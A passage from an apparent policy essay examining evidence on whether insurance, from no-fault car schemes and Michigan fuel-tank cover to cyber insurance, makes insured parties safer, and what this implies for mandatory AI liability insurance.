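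Gaudry attributed the extra deaths mainly to the flat premium. Private insurers had charged teenagers more, so more teenagers could afford to drive once the premium was flat. In California, by contrast, teenagers fell from 7 percent of drivers in 1980 to 5 percent in 1990, partly because insuring them had become so expensive, and their share of drivers in injury accidents fell as well. Flat premiums can therefore increase accidents, even if nobody drives less carefully, by making driving cheaper for the most dangerous drivers.

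Devlin thought several parts of the reform had contributed. Drivers' premiums no longer rose after an accident, and drivers could count on compensation even if they had injured themselves through their own carelessness. Devlin saw flat premiums as a natural part of no-fault, while Gaudry regarded them as a separate decision the government made at the same time. Quebec's 1992 reform supports Gaudry's view, because it tied premiums to traffic offences without ending the no-fault scheme.

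Legislatures will face the same choice with AI. They could require deployers to insure and let insurers charge dangerous ones more, or they could have every deployer pay the same rate into a common fund. The fund would be easier to run and more affordable for small firms. It would also subsidise the deployers most likely to injure someone, as Quebec's flat premium subsidised teenage drivers.

New Zealand went further than Quebec in 1974, when it replaced lawsuits over all kinds of accidental injury with a national compensation scheme. Road deaths then fell, but New Zealand also made seat belts and motorcycle helmets compulsory, and the oil crises of the 1970s sharply reduced driving. One researcher, Brown, concluded that it was impossible to isolate the scheme's effect. Two others, McEwin and Swan, used data from New Zealand and from Australia's Northern Territory, which adopted no-fault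 car insurance in 1979. McEwin estimated that no-fault had increased road deaths by 16 percent, and Swan estimated 20 percent.

These estimates are larger than most of the American ones, as one would expect if liability matters, because the American laws only partly limited lawsuits. But they depend on a few places that made many changes at once, so they are better evidence that removing liability can be dangerous than of how many deaths it causes.

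### Injuries to patients

Medicine should be a good place to look for the same effect, because some no-fault schemes cover injuries from treatment. New Zealand's is the broadest. Sweden has a patient insurance scheme, and Florida and Virginia have funds for babies who suffer certain severe brain or spinal injuries at birth.

Good evidence on how these schemes affected injury rates is scarce. New Zealand hospitals did not routinely count treatment injuries before 1974, which makes it hard to compare rates before and after the scheme. Comparing New Zealand or Sweden with a country that kept malpractice lawsuits is no easier, because doctors reviewing medical records may disagree about whether the treatment or the illness caused an injury. The number of claims is an even less reliable measure, since easier compensation should attract more of them.

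Researchers could compare Florida and Virginia, which have birth-injury funds, with neighbouring states, but the injuries covered are so rare that any effect on safety would be hard to detect. Suppose a state normally has 50 such injuries a year. If the fund made doctors less careful and the number rose by 10 percent, there would be five more, while chance alone would often change the total by seven. Researchers could combine many years of data, but obstetric care would also change over that time.

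Some American states limited how much patients could win in malpractice lawsuits. If the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors careful, smaller awards should lead to worse care. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe a 2019 review by Agarwal, Gupta and Gupta of 37 studies of such limits. Eight of the studies tested whether capping awards for pain and suffering affected the quality of care. Six of those eight found no relationship with any outcome they examined, including deaths in hospital, avoidable admissions and complications in childbirth. Five of the six studies of limits on total awards also found no relationship.

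The studies show only that a moderate change in the size of awards made little measurable difference to patients. Liability may still affect doctors, because those sued still face the time, stress and damage to their reputation that a lawsuit brings, even when the award is limited. Most doctors also have malpractice insurance, so smaller awards save money for the insurer, not the doctor. Abolishing lawsuits would be a much larger change than limiting awards.

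Liability did seem to affect doctors' behavior in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues found that after states capped awards for pain and suffering, doctors ordered fewer tests and treatments meant mainly to protect them from lawsuits. An earlier pair of reviews by Kachalia and Mello also found some evidence of this. A hospital that fears claims over its AI system might similarly add warnings and paperwork that help it defend lawsuits but do little for patients.

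## What insurers' inspections and safety requirements have achieved

A higher premium gives a firm a reason to become safer but no guidance on how to do it. Insurers can provide that guidance through loss control, which includes inspections, advice and conditions of cover. Loss control could be especially useful for AI, because an insurer can inspect a system that has no claims history.

Insurers usually start working to reduce losses before a policy begins. In a condensed version of their article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue describe pollution insurers that send engineers to a landfill to examine its construction and waste disposal. If the engineer finds a cracked liner, the insurer can charge more or refuse cover until the owner repairs it. The insurer can also send the engineer back to check the repair, and refuse to renew the policy if the owner has let the site deteriorate.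 Some pollution insurers also cut premiums by up to 30 percent for firms that join a private scheme with regular audits and stricter rules than the law's, according to *Outsourcing Regulation*.

Other insurers adapt these methods to their own risks. Product liability insurers review designs and warning labels, nuclear insurers inspect power plants, and cyber insurers may ask for particular security measures.

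Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing a loss. But sending an engineer costs money, and if the customer leaves, the next insurer may get the benefit. Trout expects insurers to put much more effort into prevention for large commercial clients than for small businesses. He also notes that an insurer that offers serious safety services can be sued over them, which is a reason to offer fewer.

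### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

The best measurement of what insurers can achieve comes from petrol stations. Before 1990, nearly all underground fuel tanks in the United States had a single wall of bare steel, which rusts. A leak can spread unseen for years and contaminate drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required tank owners to carry at least $1 million of private insurance for leaks or join a state fund that offered similar cover.

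Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds, financed mainly by fuel taxes. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or 30-year-old steel. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

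*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Where public funds existed, they were so cheap that almost every owner used them. Careful owners therefore did not move to private insurance the way safer drivers chose monitoring when American car insurers offered it.

| State | Insurance after July 1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
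|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, premium depends on the tank | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | Public fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | Public fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks per 100 sites fell by 1.53 more in Michigan than in Illinois. The difference is 23 percent of Michigan's original rate, or about 400 fewer leaks a year. Yin and colleagues estimate that this saved around $400 million over eight years, at an average cleanup cost of $125,000 per leak.

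However, Michigan started with more leaks, so its rate had further to fall. If its rate had dropped by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. By that comparison, private insurance prevented about 250 leaks a year instead of 400. The saving shrinks to roughly $250 million, but Michigan still had 27 percent fewer leaks than expected.

The new premiums gave owners a reason to replace old tanks early. In 2004 one large insurer, Zurich, charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early could save about $3,300 in premiums, and Yin and colleagues estimated that spending the money a year sooner would cost about $2,700. A past leak added only 10 to 20 percent to Zurich's premium, so the price depended mainly on risks the insurer could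 see in advance, such as a tank's age and construction, and much less on the owner's record.

About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. Between the two periods, the number of tanks over 20 years old at these stations rose by 31 percent in Illinois and 15 percent in Indiana, but did not rise in Michigan. The other half came from stations that closed. Those that closed in Michigan had been leaking more, although the state did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did.

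Federal rules were also making tanks safer. They required leak detection on existing tanks by the end of 1993 and protection against rust by the end of 1998. The rules applied in all three states, so they can't by themselves explain why Michigan did better. But insurers may have made owners comply sooner, because many refused to cover tanks that did not yet meet the federal standards. The public funds, whose main purpose was to pay for cleanup, officially required compliance too, but their administrators were reluctant to withhold money. An EPA official explained that owners and legislators regarded payment as an entitlement, and that refusing it would delay the cleanup.

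Owners hiding leaks could also explain the fall, since a leak now raised their premiums. But hiding a leak was risky, because federal law set a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak, inspectors checked the ground when an owner removed a tank, and buyers normally tested a site before paying for it. Michigan's owners may also have hurried to report old leaks before the fund closed, which would have raised the earlier rate and exaggerated the later fall. Yin and colleagues left out 1995, but that would remove only the end of such a rush.

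A more basic weakness is that only one state in the study switched. Even with data on 236,000 tanks, the study can't rule out that some other change in Michigan around 1995 caused the reduction. Nine more states had closed their funds by 2007, and Yin and colleagues called for researchers to repeat the comparison elsewhere. Until someone does, the estimated reduction of about a quarter is credible for Michigan but may not hold in other states.

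The study also doesn't measure the effect of an insurance mandate, because owners in all three states had to have cover both before and after 1995, and the EPA's rules left victims' right to sue unchanged. The change was in who provided the insurance and how they priced it. As with California's employers, the gain came from how insurers set premiums for people who already had to insure.

### Visits to workplaces

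Michigan's insurers did most of this through prices and refusals, so the result is weak evidence of whether inspections or advice work on their own. Workers' compensation insurers do more of both, visiting employers and suggesting how to rearrange equipment or train staff. Ben-Shahar and Logue, writing for the Cato Institute, claim that workers' compensation reduces injuries more effectively than direct government regulation.

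That result goes further than the Californian evidence, in which injuries fell much more after state inspectors cited employers for specific safety failures than under experience rating. Neither result isolates the effect of an insurer's advice. Coal mining deaths rose despite insurers' inspections, which is a reason not to assume that such advice works.

To measure the effect of an insurer's visits, researchers must compare the employers it visited with similar employers it did not. If the insurer sends its engineers wherever claims have just jumped, claims will tend to fall afterward even if the visits do nothing, because of regression to the mean. Employers that ask for advice are also hard to study, because a manager who invites an inspector may already be planning improvements.

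### Boilers, electrical fires and crash tests

People who want insurers to oversee AI often point to older technologies. Weil credits insurers with building the inspection systems behind boiler safety. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Insurers had good reason to inspect, because a trained engineer can find a corroded plate or a jammed safety valve before the boiler explodes.

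This is a plausible account of how insurers prevented explosions, but Weil does not estimate how many they prevented. Engineers were also learning to build better boilers, and states began to pass boiler laws, as Massachusetts did in 1907. A fall in explosions could have come from insurers' inspections, better engineering or the new laws. Factory owners also had more reason to cooperate with insurers than many AI deployers would, since an exploding boiler destroyed their own property.

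Weil argues that Underwriters Laboratories, the fire insurers' testing bureau, earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who lost money when it made mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. He thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, but he doubts it would work for AI, which may hurt people who didn't buy it.

The effects of public law and insurance are especially hard to separate in fire safety. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, but CSIS explains that its model codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Insurers then grade how well each community enforces its code and use the grades in setting premiums. *Outsourcing Regulation* argues that this pressures local governments to be stricter. If fires become rarer in a town with a good grade,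 the insurers, the council and the building inspectors may all have contributed. To isolate the insurers' effect, a researcher would need to compare towns that adopted the same code but faced different pressure from insurers.

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, which crashes new cars and publishes ratings rather than inspecting policyholders. The ratings can steer buyers towards safer models and push manufacturers to improve the rest. Ben-Shahar and Logue say they cover more kinds of danger than the government's ratings. Trout notes that insurers also lobbied for a law requiring airbags in new cars. Such a law protects even people who have never looked at a safety rating, but it also makes it hard to tell how many of the lives saved should be credited to insurers.

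If one insurer paid for crash tests, its competitors could use the results for free. A shared laboratory spreads the cost, and an AI testing institute could do the same. Joint research didn't require compulsory insurance, though. Fire insurers set up their laboratory to protect their own money, and the highway institute opened when most states still let people drive uninsured. A mandate might give more insurers a reason to fund research on AI, but these histories can't show that it would.

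### Company directors and the missing monitor

Insurers have done much less in directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, where one might expect them to do the most. Almost every public company buys this insurance, which pays when shareholders or others sue its executives. The clients are large, the claims can be enormous, and the insurer loses money when executives misbehave. *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* gives reasons from economic theory to expect these insurers to supervise their clients, including that supervision would limit moral hazard.

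Law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed brokers, underwriters and others in the directors' and officers' (D&O) liability insurance business. They found that D&O insurers neither required nor provided services to prevent losses, as Insurance Journal (2007) reported. The insurers also did not manage the lawsuits, and they let the companies choose their own lawyers.

Baker and Griffith, in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, blame this partly on the fact that managers choose the policy while shareholders pay for it. A manager who wants protection from lawsuits has little reason to pick an insurer that will ask awkward questions. The same could happen with AI if the executive who approved a risky system also chooses its insurer.

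The insurers did pay some attention to risk. In a companion article, *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, Baker and Griffith (2007) found that underwriters considered how well a company was run, especially its "culture" and "character". An underwriter can charge more to insure a company with an arrogant chief executive, but such qualities are harder to turn into conditions of cover than the age of a fuel tank.

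Verstein (2022) offers another explanation in *Changing Guards*, arguing that D&O insurers tolerate even terrible management because they can recover their losses from the same client in later years. An insurer that pays a $10 million settlement and then collects an extra $2 million a year for five years loses little except interest, so it has little reason to prevent the lawsuit. The company eventually pays for the settlement, but the executives responsible may not.

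Verstein would therefore force companies to change insurers regularly. In California, experience rating works partly because an employer can't escape its record by switching insurers. A law could require regular switching and still make a firm's record follow it, while making each insurer bear the losses that occur during its own policy. An AI mandate that kept the same insurer and deployer together for decades might weaken the insurer's interest in prevention.

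Some insurers give advice that is aimed at preventing lawsuits rather than harm. Trout cites research on employment practices insurance, which covers claims such as discrimination. Insurers in that market mostly coached employers to avoid being sued instead of helping them run a healthier workplace. A liability insurer saves money when victims can't prove their case, just as it does when nobody gets hurt. It might therefore advise an AI deployer to keep fewer records of its system's mistakes, which would reduce claims but make the mistakes harder to correct. Trout thinks strict liability reduces this danger, because a firm that owes damages regardless of fault gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

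### Insurers of police departments

Insurers' record with police falls somewhere between their records with fuel tanks and corporate boards. American cities buy liability insurance to pay for lawsuits against their officers. *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) explains that these policies often cover punitive damages and even intentional acts such as assault. That coverage could make a city less worried about misconduct, but it also gives insurers a reason to prevent it.

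Law professor John Rappaport did qualitative research on how liability insurers work with police departments. Some insurers arrange training for officers, according to WBEZ's *Liability Insurance For Police May Benefit Citizens*. Rappaport also found that many small departments receive no misconduct claims, so insurers can't use claims to judge which of them are well run.

Insurers find police misconduct that leads to wrongful convictions harder to manage than beatings or shootings, which usually produce claims much sooner. An innocent person may spend years in prison before suing, and by then the detectives responsible may have retired and the city may have changed insurers. AI deployers could also cause both harms that are noticed immediately and harms that are not. Someone injured by a delivery robot knows at once that something has gone wrong, but people rejected by a faulty hiring system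 may never find out.

Rappaport told WBEZ that large departments such as Chicago's don't buy this kind of insurance. But the LPE Project argues that nearly all municipalities depend on commercial insurers, either directly or through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. It reports that Rappaport and another law professor, Joanna Schwartz, believe insurers get police departments to adopt policies meant to reduce misconduct.

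But a new use-of-force policy doesn't necessarily reduce the force officers use. Rappaport told WBEZ that nobody had yet measured whether insurance reduced misconduct. A good test would compare shootings and serious injuries at departments whose insurers had demanded changes with those at similar departments elsewhere. Payouts would be a poor measure, since a city can reduce them by hiring better lawyers.

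### Regulation or damage control

These cases bear on a broader dispute about whether insurers can regulate safety. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to make insurers good at it. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut premiums by more than the precaution costs and attract customers. It can also charge according to risk and let each firm decide which precautions are worthwhile, whereas a regulator usually imposes one rule on everyone. Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's.

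Two other insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, are much more sceptical. The LPE Project reports that they question the evidence on police insurers and think any loss prevention is unlikely to outweigh the moral hazard insurance creates. According to Trout, they see a deductible simply as an uninsured part of the loss, not as a way of controlling moral hazard.

Much of the disagreement about whether insurers make firms safer depends on what insured firms are compared with. Suppose some uninsured firms would cause 10 accidents a year. Insurance makes them careless and the number rises to 14, then the insurer's inspections bring it down to 12. The insurer can truthfully say that its inspections prevent two accidents a year, but the firms still cause two more than they would without insurance.

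*Outsourcing Regulation* cites the Michigan study as evidence that insurance can improve safety, but the study can't establish this because it compared private insurance with a public fund that charged everyone the same. The fund may have made owners careless, and private insurers may only have reversed that effect. To show that tanks were safer with insurance than without it, the study would have needed a group of uninsured stations.

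Risk-based insurance likely produced a net gain in Michigan on theoretical grounds, though nobody has measured it. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines give small firms too little incentive to prevent leaks, because the firms can escape them through bankruptcy. Many gas stations were small businesses, and cleaning up a large leak could easily cost more than all the profit a station would ever make, so their owners often could not have paid.

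Ben-Shahar and Logue's prediction that competing insurers will reward precautions holds for fuel tanks. When three insurers quoted prices for typical filling stations in 1997, all three charged more for old steel tanks than for new fibreglass ones, and one refused to cover the oldest system. The prediction fails for directors' and officers' liability insurance, and for the small Californian employers whose past claims insurers mostly ignored.

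Small petrol stations got premiums tailored to their equipment, while large public companies got no help with prevention. This is contrary to what Trout's general rule would suggest, so customer size doesn't explain the difference. The cost of getting information explains more of it. An owner can write a tank's age and material on a form, state records can confirm both, and engineers know which tanks rust. Nobody has an equally cheap and reliable way to judge a company's character.

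*The Dark Side of Insurance*, by Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, argues that each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers have fewer accidents, but that insurers as a group need risk to stay in business. The industry's support for crash tests and compulsory airbags is hard to reconcile with some critics' suspicion that insurers don't want the world to become safer at all. But a mandate may still weaken insurers' motive to reduce risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that insurers reduce risk partly to make cover affordable and so attract new buyers. If the law already forces every deployer to buy, insurers lose that reason and can only compete for one another's customers.

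For AI deployers, the experience with fuel tanks suggests starting with precautions that an insurer can verify cheaply and that engineers already know prevent injuries. An insurer could check whether a delivery robot has rear-facing sensors or whether a remote operator can stop it. Whether a hospital's doctors feel free to overrule its diagnostic software is harder to verify, as is a chief executive's character. An insurer could ask the hospital about it in a questionnaire, but the answer would be easy to fake.

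## Cyber insurance and what it did for security

Cyber insurance pays for losses from data breaches, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and other computer failures. It is the closest precedent for AI insurance. Both cover software, which changes so fast that past claims soon become a poor guide to future ones. Attackers adapt to each new safeguard. Victims often keep incidents secret, so insurers have few public records of losses. Many policyholders also depend on the same suppliers. In July 2024, one defective update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows devices, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

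Firms mostly buy cyber insurance by choice. Most Fortune 500 companies have it and many small firms don't, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025). The history of cyber insurance can therefore show whether insurers competing for customers make software safer, but not what a mandate does.

### What the US government hoped for

In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to report breaches of personal information. People whose data had leaked began to sue, and insurers began to sell policies that paid for the lawsuits. By October 2012, when the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help this market grow, officials hoped insurance would also improve security. They hoped insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, and give discounts to companies that used them.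 Insurers could also update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that cyber insurers helped companies pay for incidents and avoid liability for them, but did little to strengthen security.

Insurers' biggest surprise came in 2019 and 2020, when ransomware claims jumped and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. A bad forecast doesn't prove that insurers had failed to improve security, but the criminals mostly did not need new techniques. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites industry reports that most attacks begin with stolen login details, which criminals get by long-established methods. So insurers could have demanded better protection against stolen passwords years earlier.

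### Questionnaires and premiums

Insurers usually judge a company's security from a long questionnaire, which may include questions about whether the company encrypts its data or uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company can truthfully answer yes to both even if it has set up the encryption badly and forgotten to protect some old accounts. A second article by Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), adds that brokers and clients press insurers to keep these checks light. An insurer that insists on more may lose customers to its competitors.

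Dutch data on backups show that the answer to a simple question can leave out a lot. *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, covers ransomware attacks from 2019 to 2022 that companies reported to the police or took to an incident response firm, which investigates break-ins and repairs the damage.

| Victim's backups | Number of victims | Share that paid the ransom |
|---|---|---|
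| None | 104 | 27% |
| Had backups, but could not restore them | 78 | 58% |
| Restored some of the data | 87 | 28% |
| Restored all of the data | 122 | 11% |

Overall, 29 percent of the victims with backups paid, against 27 percent of those without. An insurer that asked only whether a company had backups would have learned almost nothing about whether it would end up paying. It needed to know whether the backups would survive an attack, and a questionnaire can't test that. (Companies with valuable data may be more likely both to keep backups and to pay, which could explain part of the pattern.)

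According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry because they can't measure its security. A company that pays for better security may therefore save little or nothing on insurance. Similarly, Adam Abresch of the broker Acrisure told Cybersecurity Dive that software for detecting intruders can help a company get cover but doesn't always lower its premium or deductible.

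Other evidence suggests that insurers do reward some precautions. In a survey by the security company Delinea, 86 percent of organisations said they had received discounts or credits for using AI-based security tools, according to an article on longform.social. However, Delinea sells security software, and the discounts may be too small to affect what companies buy.

### Why insurers learned so little from claims

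Even with poor questionnaires, insurers might have learned which safeguards work by studying the break-ins they paid for. For *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) interviewed 69 people, mostly investigators, insurers and lawyers, to find out why this rarely happens. A company that discovers a break-in calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically runs. A lawyer then often hires and directs the technical investigators, mainly to keep their findings confidential if somebody sues. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) also attributes the lawyers' dominant role partly to this promise of confidentiality.

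Most of the lawyers discouraged investigators from writing formal reports. One explained that when people fight to get a report, it is much easier to tell them, "I'm sorry, we don't have one." Another interviewee described a long argument over whether a report could say that a server was vulnerable. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5 percent of claims.

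Some underwriters felt strongly that this secrecy stopped them learning which safeguards worked, but most insurers accepted it because they thought it served their own interests. The interviews are therefore a real example of the danger that insurers will help clients avoid lawsuits instead of harm.

The interviews do not show how much security suffered. Most of the lawyers thought companies were just as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, though a sizeable minority disagreed, and nobody measured whether companies without reports had more break-ins later. Schwarcz and Wolff were among the researchers, so the interviews are not independent support for their argument.

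Insurers have done more to limit the damage from break-ins than to prevent them. They typically negotiated investigators' fees about 30 percent below the market rate, and they gave small companies without a plan someone to call. Researchers in workers' compensation would call this secondary prevention. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, a theoretical analysis, finds that insurance can increase efforts to limit losses after a breach. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most policies still encourage companies to manage the consequences of a breach more than to prevent one.

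### What insurers changed after the ransomware losses

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that Schwarcz and Wolff's picture is becoming outdated. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. They have also agreed to require safeguards such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack, and many ask for secure backups. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but Schwarcz and Wolff also acknowledge that many insurers require common safeguards. They doubt that insurers know which ones work best or can check that companies maintain them.

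Scanning could solve part of that problem. In a publication by the Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, two employees of the cyber insurer Coalition describe how their company uses its claims. In 2024, 45 percent of ransomware claims began with unauthorised access to a virtual private network, which lets staff connect to their employer's systems remotely. Another 18 percent began with remote desktop software. An insurer can often find such weak points from the public internet and warn the customer before a criminal finds them. Coalition also runs decoy systems that attract attackers and reveal their latest methods.

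A scan from outside is closer to the monitoring devices in cars than to a questionnaire, but it can't show whether backups will work or whether staff share passwords. The figures also come from a company that sells the service, and they show how attacks began but don't measure how many the warnings prevented.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which argues for building an AI insurance market, looks for evidence of prevention in insurers' loss ratios, meaning their claims and legal defence costs as a percentage of premiums. The gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. The paper argues that accurate pricing alone can't explain such a gap, so some insurers must have chosen customers better or prevented more losses.

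That conclusion is too strong. If huge claims fell by chance among 20 equally careful insurers, a ranking would still show five good results and five bad ones. The gap between them would grow in a year when ransomware made claims larger and less predictable. An insurer can also improve its loss ratio by raising premiums or turning away risky customers, neither of which necessarily prevents a break-in. A better test would count successful attacks on similar companies whose insurers made different demands.

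Companies say that insurance affects what they spend on security. In a survey that the insurer At-Bay (2024) commissioned, 43 percent of respondents called insurance requirements a major or leading reason for their security spending, but only 13 percent worked proactively with their insurer. At-Bay sells both insurance and security services, so it benefits from the first result. In a University of California, Berkeley study of healthcare, 80 percent of respondents had added safeguards, staff or audits to qualify for cover or reduce premiums, according to FIR Risk Advisory's *When Insurance Becomes a Security Tool*. The surveys make it likely that insurers changed what many companies bought, but they do not show that those companies suffered fewer attacks.

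### Are insured companies safer?

One independent comparison suggests the opposite. *Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) compared the security of large American public companies using scores from the ratings firm SecurityScorecard for October 2022 to October 2023. Companies with cyber insurance tended to have riskier scores and suffer more attacks. The paper concludes that they were using insurance as a substitute for better defences.

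But a hospital group with old computers might buy insurance because its security is already poor. As with drivers, the comparison can't separate this kind of selection from moral hazard, so it can't show that insurance made anyone less careful. It does make it less likely that insurers have raised their customers' security above everyone else's.

Neither side has good evidence on how insurance affects the number of break-ins. Schwarcz and Wolff show convincingly why insurers would find it hard to improve security, but they don't measure how secure the insured companies would have been without insurance. Insurers can point to sensible precautions, but they don't measure this either.

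### Insurance and ransom payments

Because of ransomware, cyber insurance carries a danger that the earlier kinds of insurance did not. If insured victims pay more in ransom, crime becomes more profitable, and criminals have more reason to attack everybody else.

*Ransomware Economics* found that 44 percent of insured victims paid the ransom, compared with 24 percent of uninsured ones. The difference disappeared after controlling for factors such as backups, revenue and whether the victim had hired an incident response firm. But among victims who paid, those with insurance paid about 2.7 times as much, even after the same adjustments.

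Suppose a quarter of victims pay whether or not they are insured, and the uninsured victims who pay hand over €100,000 each. Criminals would then earn an average of €25,000 from attacking an uninsured company and €67,500 from attacking an insured one. Criminals sometimes find the insurance policy among a victim's files, so they may know how much to ask for. The difference might also come from something the researchers could not measure, such as how badly a company needed its data.

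The later study by Meurs and colleagues examined 481 attacks and again found no evidence that insurance made victims more likely to pay, although attackers gave insured victims smaller discounts. It used the same police and company records as the earlier study, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. One of its authors, Daniel Woods, also works for Coalition. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, based partly on interviews with 65 professionals, found that they disagreed about whether insurance makes payment more or less likely. On current evidence, insurance probably raises the amount victims pay, but not the share who pay.

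AI insurance would create this danger only where criminals can profit from the cover, for example by taking over a company's AI system and demanding a ransom. Cover for accidents, such as a delivery robot knocking someone down, would not create it because there is no ransom to collect.

### Does the same argument apply to AI?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to follow the same course. They assume that companies facing more liability will buy more insurance, which gives insurers a large say in which precautions companies take. A mandate on deployers would make this assumption true by law.

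Their next premise is that insurers will lack data, because companies can often keep quiet about harm done by AI. They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough for insurers to model the risk reliably. The exception should also apply to delivery robots once there are enough of them. It doesn't apply to attacks that criminals write with AI, because the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

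Trout answers that every new risk lacks data at first, and that insurers can test AI systems cheaply by trying to make them fail. Such a test could show that a hospital's model sometimes recommends the wrong dose, but not how often nurses miss the mistake or what injured patients would win in court. A duty to report incidents could supply that information, so this is the premise that legislation could change most directly. But the duty would have to apply to deployers. California's 2025 law makes large AI companies report risks and safeguards, and an insurer can learn little from those reports about how a particular hospital uses a model.

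Reports would also become outdated as AI changed. Many AI failures are accidents, which should be easier to predict than attacks by people trying to defeat a safeguard. Schwarcz and Wolff think rapid development will mostly cancel this advantage, except in narrow uses where companies have relied on AI for some time.

They also doubt that insurers can judge how careful a company is with AI, citing a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those lacked proper access controls. The figures don't show how many of the other companies lacked the same controls. Still, the finding may be encouraging for insurers, because an auditor can check who has access to a system. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to carry out such checks, which cyber insurance never developed. If the law made every insurer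 demand an audit, companies could not avoid it by switching insurers.

An audit can confirm that a safeguard exists without showing that it prevents harm. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement about which AI safeguards work, beyond broad ideas such as testing and transparency. Insurers would need incident reports that record which safeguards were in place and how they failed, but lawyers would have the same reasons as before to keep those details out of writing. Woods and colleagues suggest protecting investigators' findings from use in lawsuits, or paying public investigators to examine failures as they do transport accidents. Protecting the findings could help insurers learn, but it would make it harder for injured people to prove their case and could weaken the liability that gives companies a reason to be careful.

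Schwarcz and Wolff's last concern is that a fault in one widely used model could cause losses at many insured companies at once. Reports and audits would not remove this concern.

They therefore want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests directly, though they accept that regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers. Trout thinks even crude premiums would do some good, because a company that used AI more widely would pay more and might limit its use. That is plausible, but such premiums would give a hospital that already uses an AI system no reason to make its staff check its results.

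## Insuring losses that are rare, large or shared by many policyholders

Car and workers' compensation insurers learn from a steady supply of small claims. Insurers of nuclear plants, oil tankers and city centres see very few claims, but a single one can cost as much as decades of premiums. They therefore find it harder to tell which policyholders are careful and to survive a loss. Governments have required insurance against some of these dangers anyway, usually while limiting what private insurers must pay and finding someone else to pay above that limit.

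### Why a clean record proves so little

Suppose two firms each run a plant that could do $1 billion of harm. The careful firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and the careless one has a 1 in 500 chance. Their chances of getting through ten years without a disaster are:

careful firm: 0.999¹⁰ = 99 percent

careless firm: 0.998¹⁰ = 98 percent

The careful firm and the careless firm will both almost certainly have spotless records. If an insurer starts out thinking a firm is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten clean years should raise its estimate that the firm is careful from 50 percent to 50.25 percent. It would need about 2,900 clean years to be 95 percent sure. Even a disaster would be weak evidence, because it would leave a one in three chance that the firm was careful and had been unlucky.

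A fair premium would be $1 million a year for the careful firm and $2 million for the careless one. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge both $1.5 million, which gives neither firm a reason to take care.

An insurer can learn more from a large group. A thousand careful firms would have about 10 disasters in a decade and a thousand careless ones about 20, which is usually a big enough difference to notice. From this the insurer can judge how dangerous the group is, but not which members are careful. Few dangerous industries are that large. The US nuclear insurance scheme covers 95 reactors. If each had a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of disaster, the chance of a decade without one would be 39 percent. At 1 in 500, it would still be 15 percent.

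Insurers of rare disasters therefore have to base premiums on what they can inspect, such as a plant's design and maintenance. This worked for Michigan's fuel tanks, but engineers there had seen thousands of tanks rust and leak. Where nobody has seen many failures, an inspector can only estimate how much a precaution reduces the risk.

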